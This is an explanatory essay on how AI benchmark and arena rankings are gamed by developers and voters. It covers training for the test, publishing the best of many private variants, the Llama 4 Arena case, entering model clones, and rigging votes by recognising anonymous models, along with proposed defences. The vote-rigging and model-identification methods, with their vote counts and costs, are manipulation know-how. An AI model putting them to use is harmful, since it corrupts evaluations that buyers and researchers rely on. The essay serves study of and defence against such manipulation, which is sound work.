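A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An invented example with two developers shows why one may not exist. Without special preparation, model A, the better model, scores 70 and model B scores 68. Each extra point costs $1 million, first place is worth $10 million, second place is worth nothing, and ties go to A.

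| Points A adds | Points B adds | Scores (A, B) | Who would do better by changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70, 68 | B adds 3 points and takes first place |
| 0 | 3 | 70, 71 | A adds 1 point and wins on the tie |
| 1 | 3 | 71, 71 | B adds a fourth point |
| 7 | 9 | 77, 77 | B gives up, since a tenth point would use up the whole prize |
| 7 | 0 | 77, 68 | A stops too, since it would win anyway |

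After the last row, both developers are back where they started, and B again has a reason to train. The table leaves out many combinations, but none of them is stable, because a loser that spent anything would have done better to spend nothing, and a winner whose rival spends nothing would do better to spend only what it needs to win. The only other combinations are those in the first two rows, where the developer in second place can profit by overtaking.

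The theorem that current benchmarks have no equilibrium holds only when some developer can move up a place for less than the move is worth, though the paper's abstract states it without that condition. If first place were worth only $2 million in the example, B would not spend $3 million to get it, and neither developer would train for the test. The theorem also doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which developers choose their effort at random. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the race settles, the models finish in the right order. They expect trouble where scores are close together, as on tests that the best models have nearly solved or new ones that are too hard for all of them.

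### Giving every model the same practice

Chen and colleagues analyse a remedy called train-before-test, in which the organiser gives every model the same training for a test before scoring it. Suppose this raises model A to 85 and model B to 83. The easy gains are gone, so each further point now costs $5 million. B's developer would have to spend $15 million to win a $10 million prize, so it spends nothing, and A's developer has no reason to spend anything either. This is the only equilibrium, and the better model finishes first.

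The general proof depends on several conditions:

- With equal training, a better model gets a higher score.
- Extra training helps less and less, and scores level off.
- Catching up doesn't get easier for a weaker model as the target score rises.
- Each further unit of training costs a developer at least as much as the one before.
- Ties don't go to the weaker model.
- The organiser's training is long enough that, at every rank, overtaking the next model costs at least as much as the higher place is worth.

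Chen and colleagues tried the idea on five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, using the common-sense test Winogrande. Without common training, they estimate that 18 additional training steps would let one model overtake another. After every model has trained for 3,000 steps, the estimate rises to 384,668. They got that figure by fitting curves to the first 3,000 steps and extending them to more than 100 times that length, for a single family of models. The exact number is therefore unreliable, but the result is good evidence that overtaking becomes much harder.

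Common training evens out models' familiarity with a type of task, but it may not fully correct for deliberate manipulation. If one developer has trained its model on the test's actual answers, practice on other questions doesn't give rival models those answers, so the developer may keep part of its advantage.

### What happened to the rankings of 61 models

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested the method on 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families, none larger than 14 billion parameters. They ranked the models on each benchmark before any fine-tuning. Then they fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, using that benchmark's own training questions, and ranked the models again. For each model and benchmark, they tried three training settings and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions,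 which left 1,464 fine-tuned models.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the common training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put about 76 of every 100 pairs of models in the same order before the training and about 88 after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Tau for the two mathematics tests rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so even tests of the same subject had disagreed a lot before the training.

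The common training seems to uncover differences in quality that the models already had. If it simply made models more alike, the agreement would mean little, but Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this. They measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release, so none of them could have already trained on it. Before the common training, rankings by this measure agreed only moderately with the benchmark rankings (0.48). Agreement rose to 0.74 when they trained the models for both the text and the benchmarks. For models without instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests), even the prediction scores from before any fine-tuning agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (0.78).

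The experiment suggests that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, and that developers would benefit less from concentrating on a few tests in a suite under train-before-test. But Zhang and colleagues can't tell how much of the unequal preparation was deliberate. They also didn't inflate any model's scores on purpose, so it is unclear how well the method would work against a developer determined to do so. They excluded six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and this may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

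### Cost, closed models and agents

Fine-tuning every model for every test is expensive. Zhang and colleagues reply that an organiser could use fewer benchmarks, since the rankings now largely agree. That may be enough to choose a general-purpose model, but it doesn't help a buyer who needs a score for a particular kind of work.

Many benchmarks also lack suitable training questions. AIME, a mathematics competition, has no official training set, and MMLU's consists largely of reading comprehension although the test covers general knowledge. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on different substitute sets of reasoning problems, its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. Their method needs only one question with a known answer. After a first round of training on that question, the model answers each of the remaining test questions many times, and the software rewards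 the most common answer. Scores then varied by less than one point with the choice of the first question. To check that the model wasn't just adapting to the questions it trained on, they trained it on half of a test and scored it on the other half, with nearly the same results.

Getting access to models is the hardest problem. An organiser needs either a model's weights (the file of its parameters) or a service through which the developer allows fine-tuning, and some companies don't make this easy. Zhang and colleagues blame those companies and hope the method will put pressure on them. For now the method works best on open-weight models, while many of the models at the top of public rankings are closed. A fine-tuning service would only partly solve this, because the developer runs it and the organiser would have to trust that every model received the same training.

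The method may also be poorly suited to agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. Only two of the 24 benchmarks required models to write out an answer, and none involved agents. Training for agent tasks would require realistic practice environments and probably far more computing power. Rewarding the most common answer works when the answer is a number, but two correct solutions to a long programming task may share almost no lines of code. Many buyers will also use an agent as the developer ships it, so they may not care about its potential after extra training.

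### Do weaker developers train more for the test?

In the two-developer example, the weaker developer starts the race because the stronger one is already first. In the game of Chen and colleagues, a developer's incentive to train for the test depends on how far away the next place is and how much it is worth. If only first place is rewarded, the developer of a model in twentieth place has no reason to train it for the test unless it can pass all nineteen models above it. If the top ten all get attention, the temptation is greatest just below tenth place. *Gaperon* gives an idea of how much a weak entrant could gain. Its clean 24-billion-parameter model had a lower average score than all four rivals in the comparison, while the contaminated version beat two of them.

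Raman and colleagues study a contest in which rewards rise gradually rather than in jumps, and they show that it has a stable outcome if the returns on investment diminish fast enough. They also find that developers improved most where they lagged. This is consistent with weaker entrants preparing harder for the ranking, but it is equally consistent with honest work, because the data don't separate benchmark-specific training from real improvement. A company whose model is poor at coding has good reason to fix that whether or not anyone ranks it.

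## Submitting many versions and publishing the best

A developer can raise its score without any extra training for a test by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Every score contains some luck, so the version with the highest score is usually luckier than the rest as well as better. On an arena, developers can do this with private variants, which are versions they test before release without having to publish the results.

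### What luck is worth in rating points

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Each variant's rating is based on a limited number of votes, so it has a random error, whose typical size is called the standard error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about two standard errors too high.

To convert this into rating points, take a model with 2,000 votes against rivals of equal strength. Its share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√2,000, or 1.1 percentage points. Near even odds, one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points, so the standard error of the rating is about 7.8 points. More generally, ignoring ties and any error in the rivals' ratings:

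standard error in rating points ≈ 347 / √(number of votes)

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In rating points, with 2,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 17 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten variants. A 16-point bonus is more than twice the gap between the top two models in Arena's November text ranking.

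Real variants differ in quality, so testing them also helps the developer find a better model. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 will be about 25 points above the average variant. Roughly 16 of those points reflect quality and the rest luck. Quality here means only that voters prefer the answers, which may or may not make the model more useful elsewhere.

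Votes cast after release reduce the effect of luck on the score, because the developer chose which variant to publish without seeing them. If the site keeps the 2,000 test votes and adds 2,000 new ones, a 16-point bonus from luck shrinks to 8 points, and after 18,000 new votes it is below 2. If the site discards the test votes, the bonus disappears at once, as Hays and colleagues point out. In both cases, the developer keeps the advantage of having found a better variant. But a launch announcement quotes the early score, which luck affects most.

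### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how developers used private testing on Arena. The researchers combined records of about two million battles (comparisons between two models) involving 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Because Arena's published data leave out private variants, they looked for these by collecting 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asking the unnamed models who had made them.

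The researchers attributed 27 private variants on the main arena to Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on the arena for images. The counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker, and a three-month sample will include more variants from a company that was preparing a launch. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. Several of them worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and the study grew out of their complaints as participants.

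"The Leaderboard Illusion" concluded that Arena had an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so the old policy had evidently left this unclear, which favoured the companies that knew they could.

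Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of other companies' private variants, so they measured the benefit of submitting several versions with their own models. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

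Arena objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct. The intervals extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if they are the usual 95% intervals. Two identical models would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But the objection doesn't refute the experiment, because the ranking still put one copy several places above the other, and a developer who could publish either would have chosen the higher-ranked one.

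The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another, which conflict. Arena replied that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena's figure is a much more plausible estimate of the gain from luck alone, since the formula above gives 14 points for that case and ties would reduce it somewhat. A developer could expect to gain 100 points from ten equally good variants only if each rating were based on about 30 votes. Larger gains are possible if the variants differ a lot, but then the chosen model really is better at winning votes.

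### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives a developer more data, because a developer that runs its own model for the arena sees every prompt the model receives. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. The arena also showed some models much more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for one from the startup Reka.

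The researchers estimate that over the whole period, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Counted together, these two open categories received 38.6%, close to the 40.9% that Arena reported when it accused the paper of undercounting open models. The two sides still disagree about which models voters should see most often. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer that. Singh and colleagues think a site that relies on unpaid voters should use their votes where ratings are most uncertain.

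To test whether arena data help, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures, containing 0%, 30% and 70% arena data. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 arena prompts with an AI model as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. MMLU scores did not improve. Arena data could also help on the live site, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

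Arena objected that ArenaHard contains no human votes and isn't representative of the arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings agree closely with Arena's, but that agreement might not hold for a model trained specifically on arena prompts. The experiment is good evidence that such training helps on similar prompts, but it doesn't show how many places a developer would gain on the public ranking.

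The paper ends with five recommendations, some of which Arena addressed in its reply:

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's response in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score permanently | Continue to publish only models available to the public, but mark some new scores "provisional" |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time per developer | No cap, but state openly that everyone may test several |
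| Retire the same share of closed, open-weight and open-source models | Explain more clearly how models retire |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty | Keep showing the best models more often |
| List all retired models | Mark retired models explicitly |

The last recommendation arose because 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. A model that no longer appears in battles keeps a rating based on old prompts, even if users now ask for different things.

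Arena has since kept its promise to allow several variants openly, and it now adjusts for style by default. Private testing continues, and Hays and colleagues mentioned it in March 2026 as a service Arena provides.

The "provisional" label, as Arena announced it, would be a weak safeguard. It applies only when a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, so a developer could test ten without a label and still gain 12 points by luck, compared with 16 from testing 27. Arena removes the label after 2,000 new votes. Under its earlier practice, a model could enter the ranking after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. If Arena keeps those votes in the score, half the points gained by luck would remain when the label came off.

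### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. Its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for Maverick, the mid-sized model, which put it in second place just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which Arena listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. This version was not the model that people could download.

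Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. With Arena's style adjustment, which was still optional, the model fell from second to fifth place. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the released version, once added to the ranking, stood 32nd on April 12, behind many older models. Many of the models ranked between the two versions had nearly the same score, so the thirty-place gap exaggerates the difference in score.

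Meta did not deny submitting a special version. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat (*Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, 2025). Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena would update its policies. Arena's rules at the time did not explicitly forbid what Meta had done. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* added that the label "experimental" was accurate, but that readers were not told the freely available model was different.

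A more serious rumour was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied this outright. He said users were reporting uneven quality because some services had not yet finished setting up the new models.

In early January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Slashdot's summary of the interview, *'Results Were Fudged'*. By the same account, Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was a senior insider, but he was leaving after disagreements with the company. He had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with its language models since the first Llama (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). His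 statement is important testimony about what people at Meta knew, but probably not a first-hand account of the tests.

Meta's announcement shows that it advertised the arena score of one model and released another. LeCun's remark suggests that it did something similar on other benchmarks, but only the company's test records could confirm this. The claim about training on test questions remains an allegation, and LeCun's reported words don't support it, because using different models for different tests doesn't imply training on the questions. No one has shown that Meta chose the experimental version because it scored highest among the 27 variants. That would be a natural reason to test so many, but the other scores have never been made public.

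Luck probably played only a small part in this case. Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, and voters did prefer it, so new votes would not have brought its score down to the released model's level. Publishing the scores of all 27 variants would have solved the problem only if someone had also checked that the tested and released models matched.

### Entering copies in the public ranking

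Even without private testing, a developer can benefit from luck by entering several clones, identical or nearly identical copies of one model, in the public ranking and waiting for one to do well. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of finishing first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 36%, because it has five of the fourteen entries.

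Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. They chose conditions that favour the arena, with voters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Even then, once there are enough models and votes, submitting another copy of a model helps the developer whenever the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning a leaderboard the developer cares about. A copy doesn't help if the model is certain to win or certain to lose.

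A clone also affects other models' scores. Every other model now faces the clone, and random errors in the new votes can raise or lower any model's rating, including the original's. Under mean win rate, a new entrant can reorder the others even without random error, as model C did in the earlier example. A Bradley-Terry fit accounts for each opponent's strength, so the effect fades as votes accumulate, although a developer might still try to use it against a rival.

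To estimate the gains, Hays and colleagues took the ratings on Arena's largest leaderboards on January 1, 2026, and treated them as the models' true strengths. They simulated votes, first for the original list and then with one to five copies of a given model added, and recorded the best rank that any copy reached. On the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes, one extra copy raised some models by about eight places on average. The gains were much smaller on the general text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair.

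The models that gained most were in crowded parts of the ranking, where a few lucky points are enough to pass many rivals. The very best models gained little, partly because they had few places left to climb. Cloning is therefore more useful to a developer in the middle of a specialised leaderboard than to one competing for first place overall.

### Letting developers rank their own models

Limiting each developer to one copy of a model sounds like the obvious solution, but a site often can't tell whether two closed models are copies. A developer could also change a clone slightly to disguise it. Hays and colleagues propose a method called You-Rank-We-Rank that works without this information:

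1. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models, including any copies.
2. The site calculates Bradley-Terry scores from the votes as usual.
3. The site looks up each model's score and the scores of all models that its developer ranked above it. The model receives the lowest of these scores.
4. The site sorts all models by their corrected scores. If two models from the same developer are tied, the developer's own order decides.

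In the invented example below, a developer enters two copies of one model and an older, weaker model. The rows follow the developer's own ranking. The first copy is lucky in case 1 and the second in case 2.

| Model | Votes give, case 1 | Corrected, case 1 | Votes give, case 2 | Corrected, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,480 | 1,480 |
| Copy 2 | 1,480 | 1,480 | 1,500 | 1,480 |
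| Older model | 1,450 | 1,450 | 1,450 | 1,450 |

Without the correction, the developer would have a model at 1,500 in both cases. With it, the copy the developer put first always keeps its score, and the other can't finish above it. The developer has to choose which copy to put first before seeing the votes. Since the copies are equally good, submitting two gives the developer no better chance of a high score than submitting one.

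The method guarantees that, with enough models and votes, a developer can gain almost nothing compared with entering each of its different models once. Any remaining gain comes from the side effect on other scores, and its upper limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes cut the limit in half. Both results hold whatever order developers submit in. In the simulations, even five copies brought almost no benefit on average, though a few models still rose by up to two places.

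The accuracy of the ranking, however, does depend on how developers rank their own models. If they rank them correctly, the correction can't increase the largest error in the scores, and in the simulations it brought the ranking closer to the true one on all six leaderboards. But if a developer ranks a model with a true rating of 1,400 above one with a true rating of 1,500, the correction lowers the better model to about 1,400, and more votes don't help. This hurts the developer and also buyers, who see a good model ranked too low. When Hays and colleagues added random mistakes to the developers' rankings, the method still did better than the ordinary ranking until there were a great many mistakes.

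A developer may also have a reason to rank its models wrongly on purpose. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model, but only the open-weight one has a chance of winning a leaderboard, the one for open-weight models. If the developer ranks the two honestly, bad luck for the closed model will pull the other one down. It is safer to put the open-weight model first. Hays and colleagues show that this temptation fades as votes accumulate, and they offer two variants of the method to deal with wrong rankings:

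- The site can apply the correction only between models whose confidence intervals overlap. With enough votes, the data then override a wrong ranking, though the protection against clones becomes slightly weaker.
- The site can make the correction separately within each leaderboard. A developer that enters each model once then has no reason to misrank them, even with few votes, but two models may appear in one order on one leaderboard and in the opposite order on another.

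Private testing can show a developer which of its models is better. Hays and colleagues therefore consider it useful, provided that the site leaves the test votes out of the public score. Singh and colleagues would also allow it, but only if it were capped and every result were made public. Leaving out the test votes is enough to stop a lucky test result from raising the public score. Publishing every result would also let buyers see how many versions a developer had tried and how much worse the unchosen ones did.

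The method is weakest when developers can add models at any time, as they can on a real arena. A developer could enter one copy, see its score, then enter another and rank it above the first. The new copy would keep its own score, and the developer could repeat this until a copy scored high by chance. The site can't simply require new models to rank below old ones, because a company's newest model is often its best.

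## Steering the votes and prompts in arenas

A developer can also move an arena ranking without entering extra models, because its staff can vote. Arena's *FAQ* invites visitors to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. The main safeguard is that Arena hides the names of both models until the visitor has voted, and ignores votes cast after the names are revealed. An employee who can still tell which answer came from the company's own model could vote for it every time, and each vote would look like an ordinary visitor's preference.

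### Recognising an unnamed model

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily a voter can break this anonymity. The easiest way is to ask the model for its name. In one test, all seven models gave their own name or their maker's in more than 90% of replies. Arena discards votes when a name appears in the answer, so the researchers also trained simple software to recognise models by their choice of words. With well-chosen prompts, it identified most of the 22 models tested with more than 95% accuracy.

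The software's identifications would be less reliable on the site than that figure suggests, because half the answers in the test came from the target model. On the site at the time, each model took part in fewer than 2% of battles, so it wrote fewer than 1% of the answers. With an error rate of 5%, false alarms would outnumber correct identifications by more than five to one. The researchers allowed for such errors when they simulated an attack, and the attack still worked, presumably because mistaken votes are spread over many other models.

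A developer can recognise its own model more easily than an outsider can. Huang and colleagues point out that the developer could check an answer against its records of the model's output, or build a hidden statistical mark into the model's text. Making answers harder to trace to a model would therefore be least effective against the developer, which also has the most to gain.

### How many votes it takes

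The simulation used about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted only after spotting the chosen model and abstained from all other battles.

| Change in rank | Votes cast | Battles opened |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs a small number of votes but has to open about 65 battles for each one. A site can notice someone who keeps requesting battles and rarely votes.

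New models are easier to move because they have fewer votes. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can enter the ranking after 1,000 votes, and the site may show new models more often than others. Suppose a model wins half its battles against equally strong opponents. Raising its rating by ten points requires raising its share of wins to about 51.4%. An attacker can do this with 30 rigged wins if the model has 1,000 honest votes, but needs about 1,500 if it has 50,000. Rigging therefore takes the fewest votes around a model's launch, when a good score is also most useful for publicity. Later honest votes gradually dilute the effect.

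### Votes on other models' battles

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can change a chosen model's rank by voting on matchups between other models. Attackers who vote only when the chosen model appears waste most of their time waiting for it. Votes on other matchups can affect its rank because the Bradley-Terry formula fits all the ratings together. For example, if a close rival loses to a third model, the rival's rating falls and the chosen model may move above it.

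Min and colleagues also simulated attacks on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. When the attacker knew every model's identity and had 20,000 new battles, voting only for the chosen model raised it about four places on average, and rigging every battle raised it about ten. In a test where the chosen model never appeared, it still rose five or six places. The paper's abstract mentions only hundreds of rigged votes, which may be enough for a small move, but the ten-place gain took 20,000, equal to a little over 1% of the past votes.

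A more realistic test used 25 models, about 23,000 earlier votes and software that sometimes misidentified models. The average gain was about five places when the attacker had the full voting record and about three when it had only the published ratings.

None of the defences the researchers tried stopped the attack completely. Suspending users who abstained many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but an attacker can avoid suspension by voting in every battle. Software that looked for unusual voters caught many attackers, but when they cast about a fifth of their votes normally, detection fell to 20% and they lost less than 15% of their gain.

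Another defence was to discard surprising results. Even when the site threw out every win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, the attack still raised its target model six or seven places. The filter would also exaggerate differences between models, because one that fairly wins 25% of its battles against a stronger model would lose credit for all of those wins.

### What Arena changed

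Both groups warned Arena in 2024, before they published. Arena already had bot detection, limits on how often a person could vote and checks for malicious users. According to Huang and colleagues, it was adding reCAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from software) and logins. They express the aim of such defences as a cost that the site should make as high as possible:

cost of attack = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of software to recognise the model

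They put the total cost at about $440 if the site has no defences, with nearly all of it going to the software. If the site accepted each prompt only once, an outsider would need to prepare the software for every new prompt, at about $2.20 each. Moving a model from second to first place, which took 45,000 battles, would then cost about $99,000. A developer that can use its own records to recognise its model would avoid most of this expense.

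Arena's changelog records several later measures:

- In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filter for heavily repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. Another filter, for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity, removes fewer than 4%.
- In September 2025, it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.
- In January 2026, it applied its filters more consistently, and the rankings hardly changed.
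- In March 2026, it limited voting in the video arena to the person who wrote the prompt.

These filters also remove careless votes, which can do damage similar to deliberate manipulation. Zhao, Rush and Goyal found in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that a ranking can become unreliable when only 10% of votes are poor, whether the voters are hostile or indifferent.

### Why a third model matters

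Attacks through other models' battles exploit a weakness that election theorists have long known about. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. Its total therefore depends on how it ranks against every other candidate, including those with no chance of winning.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leaderboard Hacking* that Bradley-Terry rankings have the same weakness. They build on a 2024 proof by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that fitting the formula to many people's preferences amounts to a Borda count. For example, when every pair of models has the same number of votes, the best fit predicts each model's total number of wins exactly. The model with the most wins therefore gets the highest rating, whichever models it beat.

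In the invented example below, each pair of models has 100 votes, and A's developer wants it to finish ahead of B.

| Situation | A against B | A against C | B against C | A's total wins | B's total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 45–55 | 70–30 | 65–35 | 115 | 120 |
| Six voters switch from B to C | 45–55 | 70–30 | 59–41 | 115 | 114 |
| Two copies of C join | 45–55 | 70–30, three times | 65–35, three times | 255 | 250 |

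In the first row, everyone votes honestly and B leads. In the second row, A takes the lead through strategic voting, because six people vote for C over B although they think B's answer is better. In the third row, every vote is honest, but someone has used strategic nomination by adding two copies of C, which A beats more often than B does. In all three rows, most voters still prefer B to A.

The example works because the votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Under the formula, a model weaker than B should also do worse than B against C, but A does better. Collecting more votes therefore doesn't solve the problem here, although it does in the analysis by Hays and colleagues, where votes follow the formula.

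Strategic prompting raises a model's score by adding prompts on which it does unusually well. Suppose model A wins 45% of its battles with model B on ordinary prompts but 80% in one particular language. If one prompt in seven is in that language, A draws level with B overall. This requires no extra models, and the people who write the prompts can vote honestly without knowing which model is which. The skewed prompts can also affect evaluations of new models if someone reuses them.

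### Results on 100,000 votes

Fleisig and colleagues tested these tactics on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They tried to promote each model in turn, allowing up to 10,000 extra votes or prompts, or ten copies of another model. For voting, they compared a slow method that recalculates the ratings before each vote with a rule of thumb that needs almost no computing.

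| Tactic | Largest gain | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, slow method | 20 places | 23 models gained more than ten places |
| Voting, rule of thumb | 15 places | 21 models gained more than ten places |
| Prompting | 15 places | One model rose from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian |
| Nomination | 15 places | Average gain of 2.74 places |
| Prompting and nomination together | 45 places | Nine models gained more than ten places |

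Most models gained ten places or fewer from the combined attack, so a gain of 45 places in a list of 55 is an extreme case. Gains of two or three places were much easier, and many models could achieve them with fewer than 2,000 rigged votes. The easiest models to promote by voting or nomination were those just below a cluster of models with slightly higher ratings.

The largest gain from prompting is probably an overestimate. To simulate new prompts in a language, the researchers copied past battles in it, and they chose each model's best language from all those with at least 20 battles. A model can do well in 20 battles by luck, and copying those battles gives the lucky results more weight. The gains were larger when the best language had fewer battles. If real voters wrote new prompts in Hungarian, the results would be new and some of the advantage would disappear. But when the researchers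 grouped prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics instead of by language, the largest gain was still 14 places. The nomination test also repeated old results, because each copy had the same record as the original.

Models can affect one another's ranks even when nobody intends it. Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models from the data, which could move other models up or down by as many as four places. Removing Claude models had the strongest effect, probably because one of them had taken part in more battles than any other model. Some of the movement was noise from having fewer votes, but removing some families had a larger effect than removing the same number of random battles could produce.

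### From the simulation to a live ranking

For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't try any of this on a live ranking. Their main voting results also assume that the attacker recognises the models. In a separate test, their method for recognising models was right more than 80% of the time for most of the seven open-weight models, but only about 40–50% of the time for three OpenAI models. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

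Size is the best protection for the main text ranking. Fleisig and colleagues repeated the simulations with between a quarter and twice the original data, and found that the effort needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. The text ranking of November 2026 rested on 9.2 million votes, so a proportionate attack would take more than 900,000. Even 2% of the total would be about 185,000. These are rough estimates, since the largest simulated data set had only about 200,000 votes, many of them duplicates. Specialised leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are more realistic targets because they have about as many votes as the study's data.

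Much of the difference between this result and the few thousand votes that Huang and colleagues needed comes from how they counted. Their attacker cast 3,127 votes to move a model from fifth place to first but opened 206,000 battles, equal to about 12% of all the votes in their data.

### What the defences would cost

Verified accounts would make strategic voting harder, because one person could no longer pose as hundreds. Arena could then look for people whose votes nearly always help the same model, even in battles between other models. But some visitors would leave rather than identify themselves, and others might ask different questions if they were identified. Verification would also do little against a large company whose employees all have genuine accounts.

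Fleisig and colleagues also suggest stopping people from viewing many battles without voting. This would hinder attackers who wait for a particular model to appear, but honest visitors sometimes have no preference, and forcing them to choose would add noise.

A site could counter strategic prompting by sorting prompts into groups and giving every group equal weight, so that a flood of prompts in one language wouldn't increase that language's share. But the groups are hard to choose. If Hungarian counted as much as English, the overall rating would no longer reflect what most people ask. Each vote on a Hungarian prompt would also carry far more weight, which would help anyone casting false votes there. The researchers propose a version that reduces the effect of similar prompts without fixed groups, but they haven't tested it, and it may need a lot of computing.

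Their defence against nomination, called harmonic weighting, gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. The site ranks the models by head-to-head results. At full strength, a win by the tenth-ranked model counts a tenth as much as a win by the leader. At lower strengths, the site mixes these weights with equal ones.

| Strength of the weighting | Average gain from nomination | Largest gain | Agreement with the ordinary ranking (Kendall's tau) |
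|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 places | 15 places | 1 |
| 50% | 2.63 places | 10 places | 0.974 |
| 75% | 2.81 places | 8 places | 0.946 |
| 100% | 4.39 places | 12 places | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer 75%, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. Even when nobody is cheating, it reverses the order of roughly 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models. A strength of 50% seems at least as good, since it lowers both the average and the largest gain and reverses only about half as many pairs. The researchers tested the weighting only against nomination, so its effect on voting and prompting is unknown.

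Real elections offer some support for the idea. Political scientists have documented strategic voting and strategic nomination in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count. The same tactics seem to work much less well in Nauru, which uses a harmonic version.

### Has a developer done this?

No developer is publicly known to have rigged votes on an arena. Arena stated in a note in the January 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because a careful attacker who mixes in normal votes is hard to detect. People who bet on the ranking can also profit from moving it, so an attacker might not be a developer.

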